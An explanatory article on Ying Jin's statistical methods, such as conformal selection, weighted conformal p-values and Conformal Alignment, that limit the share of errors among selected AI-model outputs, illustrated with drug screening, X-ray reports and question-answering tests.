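# Ying Jin on statistical guarantees for trusting the outputs of foundation models

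## Who is Ying Jin, and why does she hold that an accurate model is not enough?

Ying Jin is a statistician at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania. She develops methods for deciding which outputs of an AI model people can act on, with a proven limit on the average share of errors among the outputs they choose. The methods work from the model's predictions and don't require knowing how it reaches them. Some of her applications involve small models that predict whether a molecule will bind to a protein. Others involve foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and people use for many tasks, like the language models behind chatbots. Her best-known work on AI is Conformal Alignment (2024), a method she developed with Yu Gui and Zhimei Ren for picking out the foundation-model outputs that meet a user's standard.

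### Career

Jin earned degrees in mathematics and economics from Tsinghua University in Beijing, graduating in 2019. She completed a PhD in statistics at Stanford in 2024 under Emmanuel Candès and Dominik Rothenhäusler. Her dissertation, according to Stanford University's *Ying Jin*, was titled "Modern Statistical Methodology for Generalizable and Trustworthy Inference". The title roughly reflects her work with each adviser. She wrote papers with Candès on when to trust black-box predictions, and studied with Rothenhäusler whether a study's result carries over to other populations.

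From 2024 to 2025 she was a postdoctoral fellow at the Harvard Data Science Initiative, where she worked with José Zubizarreta and Marinka Zitnik of Harvard Medical School. She joined Wharton in 2025 as an assistant professor of statistics and data science. According to Wharton, she also received the Institute of Mathematical Statistics' Lawrence D. Brown PhD Student Award that year.

### Conformal prediction and its average guarantee

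Suppose a chemist has a model that predicts how strongly a compound binds to a protein, and the model predicts 7.2 for a new compound. The chemist can't tell from that number alone how far off it may be. One way to find out is to compare the model's predictions with the lab's existing measurements for 99 compounds that weren't used to train it. Labelled cases held back for this purpose are called calibration data.

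The 99 compounds are informative about the new one only if it is the same sort of compound. The exact condition is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the order of the cases leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one population satisfy it, and so do random draws without replacement from a fixed library of compounds. Jin and Candès (2022) take the library example, in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, from the way drug researchers build their datasets. Each draw changes what is left in the library, so the draws are not independent, but every order is equally likely. Exchangeability fails if the chemist measured the most promising-looking compounds first and left the rest to the model.

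Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began to develop in the 1990s, uses this condition to put a range around any model's prediction. The chemist sorts the sizes of the model's 99 errors on the calibration compounds. The error on the new compound is unknown, but if all 100 compounds are exchangeable, that error is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. There is therefore a 90% chance that it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the calibration errors. If that one happens to be 0.8, the range from 6.4 to 8.0 is the prediction set. In general, for a tolerated miss rate α, the method gives a set C(X) for a case with features X and true outcome Y such that

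P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

The argument does not depend on how good the model is or how binding strengths are distributed. A worse model makes larger errors, so its ranges are wider, but they still contain the truth 90% of the time. Statisticians call such a guarantee distribution-free. For a yes-or-no question, the set contains labels instead of numbers and may be {active}, {inactive} or {active, inactive}. The last set is always right but gives the chemist no information.

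The 90% coverage is an average over random draws of the calibration data and over new cases of every kind, so coverage could be 99% on easy compounds and 50% on hard ones.

A chemist who uses the model to choose compounds for expensive testing needs to know something else. If she sends 20 compounds to the lab and 3 turn out inactive, the proportion of false discoveries is 3/20, or 15%. The false discovery rate (FDR), which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg introduced in 1995, is the expected value of that proportion:

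FDR = E[ wrong picks / max(1, all picks) ].

The maximum in the denominator makes the proportion zero when she picks nothing. Like coverage, the FDR is an average, so 15% of the picks in one batch can be wrong even if the FDR is 10%. But the FDR is based on errors among the compounds she picked, whereas coverage is based on misses among all the compounds she could have picked.

### The HIV screen

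Jin and Candès show how far apart these two quantities can be with a public dataset of 41,127 compounds tested for activity against HIV. Only about 3% were active. They trained a small neural network on three fifths of the data, kept one fifth for calibration and used the last fifth as the new compounds. For each new compound they built a conformal prediction set, which always came out as either {active} or {active, inactive}. They then picked the compounds whose set contained only "active", as a practitioner might naturally do.

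Coverage almost exactly matched the theoretical guarantee. Yet about 80% of the picks were inactive at 90% coverage, and more than 35% were still inactive at 99% coverage.

Simple arithmetic explains most of this. Suppose 300 of 10,000 new compounds are active. Coverage of 90% means that about 1,000 sets miss the truth. A set that contains both labels cannot miss, so all 1,000 misses must be compounds with the set {active}, which the chemist picks. Even if her picks also include all 300 active compounds, 1,000 out of 1,300 are wrong, or 77%. With a miss rate α and a share π of active compounds, the proportion of wrong picks cannot fall much below α/(α + π), however well the model ranks the compounds. The table compares this floor with the observed shares. The 99% figure comes from the paper, and the others come from Jin's undated talk slides, *Model-free selective inference and applications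 to drug discovery*.

| Coverage | Lowest possible share of wrong picks | Observed share of wrong picks |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 25% | over 35% |
| 90% | 77% | 83% |
| 80% | 87% | 90% |
| 50% | 94% | 95% |

Most of the trouble arises because the errors allowed across all 10,000 compounds are concentrated among the few that the chemist wants to use. The small neural network is less to blame. Accuracy, the share of all cases a model gets right, can't reveal this problem either. A program that labels every compound inactive finds no drugs, yet it is 97% accurate on these data.

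The HIV data are an extreme case because active compounds are so rare. If half the compounds were active, the same calculation would give a floor of 17% for 90% coverage, which is above the 10% a user might expect but far below 80%. Active compounds are usually rare in drug screening, though. Jin's slides give a typical figure of about 0.1% active in large laboratory screens.

The chemist can't tell from the coverage guarantee alone how much higher to set the coverage, because the right level depends on how many compounds are active and how well the model ranks them. To bring the floor down to 10% in the HIV data, she would need coverage of about 99.7%, and more than that with a real model. A safe choice is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the tolerated error by the number of new compounds. For 1,000 compounds and a tolerance of 20%, it requires coverage of 99.98%. This keeps the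 chance of even one wrong pick below 20%, which is much stricter than she needs and causes her to miss active compounds. Jin and Candès found that it had much lower power, meaning it recovered a much smaller share of the active compounds, than their own procedure, conformal selection, which sets its cutoff to target the FDR.

### Her case for a different guarantee

Jin calls what happened in the HIV screen the winner's curse, an older term in statistics. Choosing the cases that look best picks up both the truly good ones and those the model happened to overrate. As evidence that people do choose this way, her slides quote a drug-discovery paper that recommends screening the compounds with single-label prediction sets, a marketing guide that suggests spending more on advertising where the interval indicates strong demand, and a medical paper that proposes flagging cases with large prediction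 regions for human intervention. In each example, the user computes prediction sets with a guarantee that holds on average, then acts on only some of them.

Jin concludes that the guarantee should apply to the cases people act on. On a slide for a 2023 seminar, *Selection by Prediction*, Jin (2023) wrote, "Coverage on average does not imply coverage on selected". In January 2024 she gave an online talk for MLBoost titled "Selecting Trusted Decisions From AI Black Boxes", with the subtitle "Correcting Conformal Prediction for Selective Guarantees". She keeps the ranking argument of conformal prediction but uses it to give guarantees for selected cases. She has since extended the point from prediction sets to AI models in general. In *Research areas*, Jin writes that when people use AI where the stakes are high, "the challenges are not just about accuracy", and she asks what guarantees are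 possible for the cases most relevant to the problem.

Which cases those are depends on the use. An employer may want few unqualified people on a shortlist, because every interview costs money. An employer worried about fairness may care more about qualified people whom the software screened out. Jin and Candès point out that the same method can serve the second aim if the outcome is reversed, which limits the share of qualified people among the rejected. They also concede that the FDR counts every mistake equally. That is reasonable when each wrong pick wastes one interview or laboratory test, but less so when some mistakes do far more harm than others, or in medicine, where missed cases matter as well as false alarms.

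She also wants guarantees that hold for any model and any data distribution. As a doctoral student, she said in *Ying Jin*, a short biography for a University of Chicago workshop, that she aimed for methods that are "simple, robust, generalizable, and minimal in assumptions". The case for this is strongest with large neural networks. Classical error bars require a description of how the errors are distributed, and nobody has a trustworthy one for a network with billions of parameters. A method that needs only the ranks of its scores on labelled cases avoids this problem, and it still works when the developer replaces the model, if the user recalibrates.

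The conformal guarantee still requires the old and new data to come from the same distribution. The 2023 slides label it "assumption-free", which is too generous, though later slides in the same talk state this condition. In the abstract of her 2025 award lecture, *Model-free selective inference with conformal prediction*, Jin calls exchangeability the most important assumption of her selection method and says that real data often violate it. New drug candidates may have different chemical scaffolds from the known ones, this year's job applicants may differ from last year's, and patients differ from one hospital to the next. She has worked on corrections for some of these shifts, but the user has to know or estimate how the new cases differ from the old.

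Jin's work on AI agents also depends on certain conditions. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built POPPER, a system in which language-model agents design and run statistical tests of a scientific hypothesis. POPPER declares the hypothesis supported only when the combined evidence passes a threshold chosen to cap the false-positive rate at 10%. With Claude Sonnet 3.5, the rate was between 8% and 10% on three benchmarks, and on one of them the system performed about as well as nine human experts in roughly a tenth of the time. With the weaker Claude Haiku 3.5, the rate rose to 23% on one benchmark and 78% on another, because the guarantee holds only if the agents design relevant experiments and compute valid statistics.

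A limit on errors among the selected cases does not determine what happens to the others, so Jin proposes handing those to people. She has developed this approach furthest in medicine. Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer*, a page on her 2026 paper with Intae Moon and Marinka Zitnik, applies the argument from the HIV screen to patients: a model with strong average accuracy can still be unsafe, because its errors may be concentrated among the patients whom doctors treat based on its predictions. Under their method, doctors act at once on the predictions that pass an error limit, and the remaining patients go on to further tests or expert review, each with a set of possible diagnoses.

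Jin writes that AI has "revolutionized decision-making and scientific discovery", and her slides present cheap, fast drug discovery as a promise that false leads could spoil. Her research page and the abstracts and slides of these talks describe more immediate harms than extinction risk, and do not discuss that risk or regulation. The harms she and her co-authors describe there are laboratory money spent on inactive compounds, unnecessary treatment, and delayed care.

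## How does conformal selection limit the share of wrong picks?

Conformal prediction gives the chemist a range for each compound, but she has to decide which compounds to send to the lab. In conformal selection, Jin and Candès treat that decision as a batch of hypothesis tests, one for each new compound, and set one cutoff for the whole batch.

### The algorithm

The chemist first fixes a criterion. Say the binding strength Y must exceed a threshold c of 6. For each new case j, the hypothesis under test is that the case fails:

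H_j: Y_{n+j} ≤ c_j.

Rejecting the hypothesis means picking the compound. The hypothesis concerns the random outcome of a single case, whereas a classical hypothesis concerns a fixed unknown, such as a drug's average effect, so the p-value has a different meaning here.

Next she needs a score V(x, y), built from the model, that never goes down as the outcome y goes up. A simple choice is the outcome minus the model's prediction, y − μ̂(x). For the n calibration compounds she knows the outcome and computes V_i = V(X_i, Y_i). For a new compound she puts the threshold in place of the missing outcome and gets V̂_j = V(X_{n+j}, c_j). A compound with a predicted strength of 7.2 scores 6 − 7.2 = −1.2. If it fails, the model has overshot by at least 1.2, and she can look up how often that happened on the calibration compounds. The conformal p-value is that frequency, with the new compound itself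 counted in:

p_j = [ #{i : V_i < V̂_j} + U_j · (1 + #{i : V_i = V̂_j}) ] / (n + 1),

where # means "the number of" and U_j is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. A simpler version sets U_j to 1. If the model overshot by more than 1.2 on 2 of 99 calibration compounds, with no ties, the simpler version gives 3/100. A small p-value is strong evidence that the compound meets the criterion.

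For a fixed criterion Jin and Candès recommend a "clipped" score, M · 1{y > c} − μ̂(x), which adds a huge constant M to every case that meets the criterion. Those cases then score too high to count against anything, so only the failures matter. If ties count against the new case, the p-value becomes

p = (1 + number of calibration cases that fail the criterion and score at least as high as the new case) / (n + 1),

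where a case's score is now just the model's prediction. In their simulations the clipped form always found the most good cases.

The cutoff comes from the Benjamini-Hochberg rule. With m new cases and an FDR limit q, the rule finds the largest k for which at least k of the p-values are at most qk/m. It then uses that qk/m as the cutoff and selects every case with a p-value at or below it. Here is the calculation for 99 calibration cases, five new cases and a limit of 0.2.

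| Rank k | Failing calibration cases that score at least as high | p-value | Cutoff (0.2 × k/5) | Estimated share of wrong picks in the top k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 5% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 7.5% |
| 3 | 5 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 10% |
| 4 | 17 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 22.5% |
| 5 | 40 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 41% |

The third case is the last one under its cutoff, so the chemist picks the first three. The final column shows the reasoning behind this rule. Picking every case with a p-value up to 0.06 includes at most 5 × 0.06 = 0.3 failing cases on average, which is 10% of three picks. Picking four would include up to 0.9, or 22.5%. The rule takes the longest list for which this estimated share stays within the limit.

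### Why the limit holds with any number of labels

Suppose someone knew the true outcome of a new case and computed its p-value from that outcome instead of the threshold. This "oracle" p-value is the rank of one score among n + 1 exchangeable scores, so it is at most t with a probability of at most t. If the case fails, its true outcome is no higher than the threshold, and so its true score is no higher than the one the chemist used. Her p-value is therefore at least as large as the oracle's. It follows that

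P(p_j ≤ t and Y_{n+j} ≤ c_j) ≤ t for every t between 0 and 1.

Suppose the rule picks R of the m cases, using a cutoff of qR/m. If R were fixed in advance, each case would have a probability of at most qR/m of being a wrong pick. Each wrong pick adds 1/R to the share of wrong picks, so each case would add at most q/m on average, and all m cases together would add at most q.

But R depends on the same calibration data as the p-values. Jin and Candès handle this by using positive dependence, which means that a calibration draw that makes one p-value small tends to make the others small too. Yoav Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli had shown in 2001 that the rule still limits the FDR under this kind of dependence. The resulting theorem keeps the FDR at or below q for independent draws from one population, with any model and any number of labels. A second theorem covers exchangeable data without ties,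 such as random draws from a fixed compound library. Both theorems require the user to train the model on other data and choose the threshold without looking at the calibration outcomes. The threshold may vary by case, so a doctor could look for patients whose cholesterol next month will exceed today's reading.

The bound on a single conformal p-value limits the chance that a new case both fails and gets a small p-value. It doesn't limit the chance of a small p-value given that the case fails, as a classical p-value would. Suppose half of all cases fail. In the clipped form, a failing new case ranks at random among the failing half of the calibration cases, so its p-value is spread evenly between 0 and about 0.5 and falls below 0.05 about 10% of the time. Since only half of new cases fail, failures with a p-value below 0.05 make up about 5% of all new cases.

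That is enough to limit errors among the picks, but it doesn't cap the share of all failing cases that get picked. Comparing new cases only with failing calibration cases gives a slightly stronger guarantee but reduces power. The loss was tiny in the HIV screen, where 97% of compounds are inactive, but large in a dataset of 215 job applicants.

### What the limit costs

In the HIV screen, about 80% of the picks made using 90% prediction sets were wrong. Conformal selection was run with the clipped score and the same kind of small neural network. Over 100 random splits of the data, each with about 8,200 new compounds, it gave these averages.

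| FDR limit | Wrong picks | Active compounds found | Compounds picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.6% | 7.9% | 26.5 |
| 20% | 19.6% | 17.4% | 64.2 |
| 50% | 49.5% | 41.0% | 240 |

The error rates are almost exactly at their limits, but at the 10% limit the chemist misses more than nine in ten of the active compounds. Jin and Candès trained the network only briefly, and a better model would probably find more. A bad model finds fewer good cases, but the error limit still holds. In their simulations, three standard learning algorithms had broadly similar error rates, but in some settings they found drastically different shares of the good cases.

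The Bonferroni correction is far stricter. It picks only cases with a p-value of at most q/m, which is 0.04 in the five-case example, so it would pick only two compounds. In simulations with 1,000 calibration cases and a 10% limit, its error rate was close to zero and it found almost nothing. For the HIV comparison, Jin and Candès had to cut the batch to 1,000 compounds because the Bonferroni cutoff for the full batch was below the smallest p-value the calibration set could produce.

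Conformal selection has a milder version of the same problem when labels are few. With 99 calibration cases, no p-value in the simpler form can be below 0.01. If the chemist has 500 new compounds and sets an FDR limit of 0.05, the cutoff for rank k is 0.0001 × k, which doesn't reach 0.01 until k is 100. She therefore gets at least 100 picks or none. She could get 100 picks if 100 compounds had p-values of 0.01, or 200 picks if 200 had p-values of 0.02 or less. If only about 15 of the 500 compounds are active, any list of 100 or more is at least 85% wrong, so the guarantee can hold only because the method nearly always returns an empty list. For a list of just one pick to be possible, she would need at least 500/0.05 − 1 = 9,999 labels.

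*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) covers cases where some wrong picks do more harm than others. It replaces the count of errors with a loss between 0 and 1, such as the money wasted on an inactive compound, and limits the average loss per pick. The method uses e-values in place of p-values. An e-value here is a non-negative number, computed from the calibration data, whose product with the unknown loss averages at most 1. When the loss can only be 0 or 1, the procedure reduces to conformal selection.

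### When the new cases differ from the old

All of this assumes exchangeable data. A college that wants to predict which applicants will graduate doesn't have them, because it knows the outcomes only of the students it admitted. Jin and Candès (2023), in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, extend the method to covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the relation of outcome to input does not. Each case gets a weight w(x), which measures how common its features are among new cases relative to calibration cases. The p-value becomes a weighted share:

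p_j = [ Σ w(X_i) · 1{V_i < V̂_j} + w(X_{n+j}) ] / [ Σ w(X_i) + w(X_{n+j}) ],

where both sums run over the calibration cases.

Suppose a chemical scaffold appears in 10% of the calibration compounds but 40% of the new ones. Compounds with the scaffold get a weight of 0.4/0.1, or 4, and the rest get 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. The third compound in the worked example had five failures ranked above it and a p-value of 0.06. If it has the scaffold, as do two of those five failures and ten of the 99 calibration compounds overall, its weighted p-value is about 14/103, or 0.14. The evidence for it is much weaker because the model's mistakes are concentrated in the kind of compound that is more common among the new compounds.

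With weighting, the joint bound still holds for each case taken alone, but the p-values may no longer be positively dependent. With equal weights, a p-value is small only because few calibration scores lie below the new case's score, which suggests that calibration scores are high and that the other p-values will be small too. With unequal weights, a p-value can also be small because the calibration cases drawn happen to carry little weight, and the same draw can push other p-values up. Jin and Candès constructed an example of this and found it most likely when low scores have large weights.

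They proved that the Benjamini-Hochberg rule keeps the FDR within the limit as the calibration set grows without bound, provided the weights are bounded. The rule also stayed within the limit in all their experiments, but they did not prove that it always does so with finite samples. Lim (2026), in *Almost Controlled*, showed that it can exceed the limit, using a counterexample certified in exact arithmetic. With 80 calibration cases, eight new cases and a 10% limit, the FDR is 11.4%. The example needs extreme weights, with the largest 137 times the smallest. Lim also proved that the relative excess is at most of order √(Bm/(nq)) when that quantity is small, where B is the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest. For a chemist with many labels and mild weights, any excess from using the plain rule should therefore be small.

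*Weighted conformalized selection*, the procedure that Jin and Candès propose, has an exact guarantee. It gives each new case its own cutoff:

1. To judge compound j, add it to the calibration set, with the threshold standing in for its outcome, and recompute the p-values of all the other new compounds.
2. Run the Benjamini-Hochberg rule on those p-values, with compound j's own p-value set to zero, and let R_j be the number of compounds it selects.
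3. Let compound j through if its weighted p-value is at most qR_j/m.
4. Prune the compounds that got through, because each one faced a different count. In one version, the user draws a random number ξ between 0 and 1 and keeps the compounds with ξR_j ≤ r, where r is the largest number for which at least r compounds remain.

The first step makes the proof work. Suppose we put a failing compound j and the calibration cases into one unordered pile. Given the pile, the weights determine how likely each member is to be compound j, and so how likely j is to have a small p-value. The count R_j depends only on the pile and the other new compounds, and gives no further information about which member is j. The earlier argument for a fixed R therefore still applies, and each compound again adds at most q/m.

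Because the pruning is random, two runs on the same data can return different lists, although the difference fades as the calibration set grows. Jin and Candès also offer a version without randomness, but they advise against it, and it selected nothing in their simulations of individual treatment effects. In a version of the HIV screen where they favoured promising compounds for calibration, the procedure kept errors at or below limits of 10%, 20% and 50%, apart from random fluctuation. They knew the weights exactly in this test because they had created the bias themselves.

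A chemist usually has to estimate them, for instance by training a classifier to tell old compounds from new ones. If γ is the largest factor by which an estimated weight is off in either direction, Jin and Candès show that

FDR ≤ q · E[ γ² / (1 + q(γ² − 1)/m) ].

For 100 new compounds and a 10% limit, weights that are off by up to a factor of 1.2 raise the bound to about 14%, and a factor of 2 raises it to about 40%. These bounds are worst cases, and the actual error rate may be much lower. But γ is the largest error in the weights over all possible inputs, so one rare type of compound with a badly estimated weight is enough to make the bound useless.

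### Does covariate shift describe real data?

Even perfect weights don't help if the relation between outcome and input has changed as well. The chemist can't check this without outcomes for the new compounds. In *Beyond reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2025) used data with known outcomes from two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same social-science experiments. The data cover 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. For each pair of sites, they predicted the effect measured at the second site, using the full data from the first but only the participants' characteristics, such as age, education and political ideology, from the second.

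Intervals that ignored the differences between sites contained the measured effect less often than the intended 95%. Intervals that reweighted participants to correct for covariate shift also fell short, and some did worse than no correction because they understated the remaining uncertainty. Reweighting didn't reliably move the estimates closer to the truth either. The laboratories were trying to run identical experiments, which should have made the covariate shift assumption more likely to hold.

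Jin and colleagues measured, in standard deviations, how far the average characteristics at two sites differed and how far the effect at the second site departed from what those characteristics would predict. The first number was usually larger. Their explanation is that many small accidents perturb a replication in all directions, so the size of the visible differences indicates the size of the hidden ones. Researchers can therefore widen the interval around the reweighted estimate in proportion to the visible shift. In *Beyond Reweighting*, the preprint of the study, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) reported that such intervals reached 95% coverage for most hypotheses and were much narrower than intervals built for a worst-case shift.

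This correction applies to the average effect in a study and doesn't give an FDR limit for individual picks. It is intended only for accidental differences between sites, so it doesn't cover a study where one site deliberately recruits students and another recruits middle-aged people. Weighted conformal p-values, however, can work best when the selection is deliberate. If a lab chose which compounds to measure using only recorded features, the covariate shift assumption holds by design. The assumption is much less safe when the calibration data come from one hospital and the patients from another, since the hospitals may differ in ways that nobody recorded.

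A user with labelled data from several hospitals has an option that needs no weights. In *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction*, Yang and Jin (2026) build one prediction set that works for a patient from any of the hospitals, even if nobody knows which. For each possible answer, they compute a conformal p-value against each hospital's calibration data and keep the largest. An answer is excluded only if it looks implausible at every hospital, so the result is the union of the separate sets. It contains the truth with the chosen probability for each hospital and for any mixture of them. This holds even if the relation between input and outcome differs between hospitals.

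Combining prediction sets across sources makes them larger. Yang and Jin reduce this increase by training a shared score that gives more weight to whichever source is hardest to cover for a given input. In simulations, this made the sets about 34% smaller than a plain union for classification and 22% narrower for regression. They also tested the method on satellite images from six world regions, medical-use surveys, and wealth estimates for urban and rural areas. In the wealth data, calibrating on one type of area and predicting for the other lowered coverage to about 60%, against a target of 90%, while the combined sets stayed close to the target.

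The method gives no guarantee for a hospital that does not resemble any mixture of the labelled hospitals. It also guarantees coverage rather than control of the FDR, so a doctor who acts only on the prediction sets that look decisive has the same problem as in the HIV screen.

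## What does Conformal Alignment certify about a foundation model's output?

The chemist's criterion is easy to state because binding strength is a number, but a paragraph from a language model doesn't come with one. In *Conformal Alignment*, Gui, Jin and Ren (2024) create one by scoring outputs against what an expert wrote, then apply conformal selection to the scores. The user gets a list of certified outputs, and the FDR limit is the maximum expected share of them that would fail the comparison with an expert's version.

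"Alignment" here means a property of the output, chosen by the user. For an X-ray report, the certificate concerns how similar the report is to the one a radiologist would have written. In AI safety, the word usually refers to whether a model's goals match what people want, which this method doesn't measure.

### From labelled cases to a cutoff

Suppose a hospital has a model that drafts reports on chest X-rays. It also has radiologists' reports for a few hundred scans that the model wasn't trained on.

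1. The model drafts a report for each of these scans, and a scoring rule compares the draft with the radiologist's report. In the published tests the resulting alignment score is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
2. The hospital splits the scans at random. On one part it trains a small predictor, which estimates how likely a draft is to pass from signs that are available without a radiologist.
3. It applies the predictor to the remaining scans, which are the calibration data, and to the new scans.
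4. It computes a conformal p-value for each new draft and applies the Benjamini-Hochberg rule, which amounts to a cutoff on the predicted score. Drafts above the cutoff go to the doctors, and the rest go to a radiologist.

Suppose there are 150 calibration scans and 500 new ones, and 200 new drafts and two failing calibration drafts score above some cutoff. A new draft at that cutoff has a p-value of 3/151, so the estimated number of wrong picks is 500 × 3/151, or about 9.9, which is just under 5% of the 200. A third failing calibration draft above the cutoff would raise the estimate to 6.6%, and the hospital would need a higher cutoff to meet a 5% limit.

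Conformal Alignment leaves the foundation model unchanged. The predictor can be as simple as a logistic regression, and most of its inputs measure consistency. For each question in their language-model tests, Gui and colleagues generated 20 answers, treated the first as the output, and measured how closely the 20 agreed in wording and meaning. They also gave the predictor the language model's own estimate of whether its answer was true.

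### The question-answering tests

The tests used two Meta models that are far behind current ones, OPT-13B from 2022 and LLaMA-2-13B-chat from 2023. The questions came from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, and CoQA, where the answer depends on a given passage. Each trial had 500 new questions, and Gui and colleagues averaged the results over 500 trials. An answer passed if its rouge-L score against the reference answer was at least 0.3. Rouge-L runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many words two texts share in the same order.

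The error rates stayed within the limits for both models. At a 5% limit on TriviaQA, the power was about 0.5 for LLaMA-2 and close to zero for OPT. About three quarters of LLaMA-2's answers passed, so the method certified roughly 40% of all its answers. Only about half of OPT's answers passed.

Some of this loss is unavoidable. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) shows that if a model's error rate μ is above the limit q, any method that keeps the error rate of released answers within the limit must withhold at least (μ − q)/(1 − q) of all answers. This minimum is about 21% for LLaMA-2 and 47% for OPT. Conformal Alignment withheld about 60% of LLaMA-2's answers and nearly 100% of OPT's, so more than half of the loss came from the difficulty of telling right answers from wrong ones with a small predictor and limited labels.

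Gui and colleagues tested certifying answers by the model's own rating of how likely they were to be true. For a 5% limit, they certified every answer rated at least 95% likely, and they set the thresholds for other limits the same way. This broke the limits on both datasets and still found fewer good answers than Conformal Alignment. When they calibrated a predictor that used only this rating, the limit held, but for OPT the rating was one of the two least useful inputs they tried. The most useful was agreement in wording among the 20 answers. A mistake that the model repeats 20 times will get a high predicted score, but such mistakes also appear in the calibration data and raise the cutoff. As a result, fewer good answers are certified, but the limit still holds.

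Gui and colleagues found that a few hundred labelled questions were enough for fairly high power. They used 20% of the labels to tune the inputs, 50% to train the predictor and 30% for calibration. As in the drug example, having few calibration cases also rules out short lists. The arithmetic below is for 500 new questions and a 5% limit.

| Labelled questions | Calibration cases | Shortest possible non-empty list |
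|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 323 |
| 500 | 150 | 67 |
| 2,000 | 600 | 17 |

A hundred labels can therefore be enough for a model that is usually right, but they help little when the model is weak and the limit is strict.

### X-ray reports and newer models

For the X-ray test, Gui and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, built from an image encoder and GPT-2, on 43,300 cases from a public database. A draft passed if it agreed with the radiologist's report on at least 12 of 14 findings. The error rate again stayed within the limit over 500 runs. With 500 labelled scans, the method had useful power, although less than in the question-answering tests. All the scans came from one database, so the test didn't involve any shift between old and new patients.

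The limit should also hold for a 2026 model after recalibration, but the power figures don't carry over. If 97% of a model's answers pass, a user with a 5% limit could release every answer without selection. The method is then useful for harder questions or stricter limits, and stricter limits need more labels. With 150 calibration cases, 500 outputs and a 1% limit, the method can select only 332 or more outputs, or none.

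Researchers have been slow to test newer models. *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes* (2025) applies Conformal Alignment to questions that arrive one after another, but still uses LLaMA-2-13B-chat. Kotte tested six open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, Gemma-3 and Ministral families, using related methods that cap the error rate among released answers with 90% confidence. The models' average confidence was between 74% and 97%, while their error rates ranged from 3% on one task to 80% on another. That fits what Gui and colleagues saw with older models. With the error rate capped at 10%, Kotte could certify almost nothing outside the easiest task, largely because the models were wrong too often. When Kotte calibrated on one dataset and tested on another, the standard method missed the target in 14 of the 16 transfers where the model's error rate was above the limit.

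### What passes the criterion

One TriviaQA question asks for the name of the club where Sally Bowles works in the 1972 film *Cabaret*. LLaMA-2 answered "Kit Kat Klub", which is right. The reference answer was "KitKat". Rouge-L compares whole words, so it found no overlap and marked the answer wrong. The predicted score was 0.505, above the cutoff of 0.388, so the method would certify this correct answer and count it as an error.

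Mistakes of this kind only make the method stricter than it needs to be. Passing a wrong answer is worse. For example, "John Tyler" would pass against a reference of "John Adams", because the names share one word out of two and so score 0.5. If 5% of the certified answers score too low to pass, and 5% of those that pass are wrong, the true error rate is almost 10%, and the extra errors can't be detected from the calibration data.

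The X-ray criterion is also loose. A draft that describes a normal chest could pass for a patient whose only abnormality is a collapsed lung, because the criterion allows two of the 14 findings to differ. It also treats "uncertain", "negative" and "not mentioned" as the same, and weights every finding equally. In one example from Gui and colleagues, the predictor rightly gave a low score to a draft that described an enlarged heart where the radiologist saw a normal one. In another, a draft passed although it left out mild degenerative changes in the spine. That omission may not matter to a doctor looking for pneumonia, but the score doesn't account for which omissions matter.

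Gui and colleagues write that the choice of score "remains an open problem". They cite evidence that the software they used to extract the findings can disagree with human evaluation, and they suggest using human judgments as the labels. It seems a hospital could afford human labels for a few hundred cases, and these would add more to the certificate's value than a better predictor would.

### What a 5% limit allows

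The FDR is an average, taken partly over draws of the calibration data, so controlling it doesn't guarantee that any single report is correct or that any single batch has a low error rate. Suppose a hospital certifies 20 reports, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent. There is a 64% chance that at least one is wrong and about an 8% chance that three or more are. The guarantee is also the same for a report that barely cleared the cutoff as for one far above it, and the error rate may be much higher for one disease than for another.

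Empty lists count as error-free, which loosens the limit further. If the method returns nothing half the time, the lists it does return could be 10% wrong on average and still satisfy a 5% limit.

If a hospital calibrates once and keeps the same cutoff for a year, its error rate all year depends on which calibration examples it happened to draw. It might prefer a guarantee that its particular cutoff is safe. Dong and Shinnou (2026) offer one in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*. For each candidate cutoff, they compute an upper confidence bound on the error rate among accepted answers, then choose the loosest cutoff whose bound is within the limit. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, the long-run error rate at that cutoff is within the limit. They report that error rates stayed within the limits in tests on seven language models.

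This stronger guarantee requires more evidence. Their theorem divides the allowed chance of failure among all the candidate cutoffs. With 50 candidates and 200 accepted calibration answers, the simpler of their two bounds can't certify a 10% limit on the error rate even if all 200 answers are right. The sharper bound can, because it puts the error rate below about 3.4%. The algorithm they print leaves out this division and takes its candidates from the calibration data, so their proof doesn't cover it as written. Gui and colleagues avoid the division, but their guarantee holds only on average.

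### Sets of answers and vaguer answers

Two other methods use conformal ideas to make language-model outputs more reliable. Conformal language modeling (Victor Quach and colleagues, 2023) adds generated answers to a set until the set contains at least one acceptable answer with a chosen probability. Conformal factuality (Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto, 2024) makes a single answer less specific until what remains is correct with a chosen probability. For example, it might shorten "born in Vienna in 1912" to "born in Vienna".

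Gui and colleagues object that a set of answers leaves the user to find the right one. They ran conformal language modeling on TriviaQA with LLaMA-2. For a tennis question, the set contained only "bagel", which was correct. For a question about the brothel in *The Best Little Whorehouse in Texas*, it contained the correct "chicken ranch" and three versions of "Miss Mona's". More than 40% of the sets had at least four distinct items, and for nearly 30% of the questions, fewer than a fifth of the items were acceptable. The first figure somewhat overstates the confusion because it counts different wordings of one answer as separate items. The four items in the brothel set, for example, amount to two answers. The second figure supports the objection better, since it means that the user often has to find one good answer among many bad ones.

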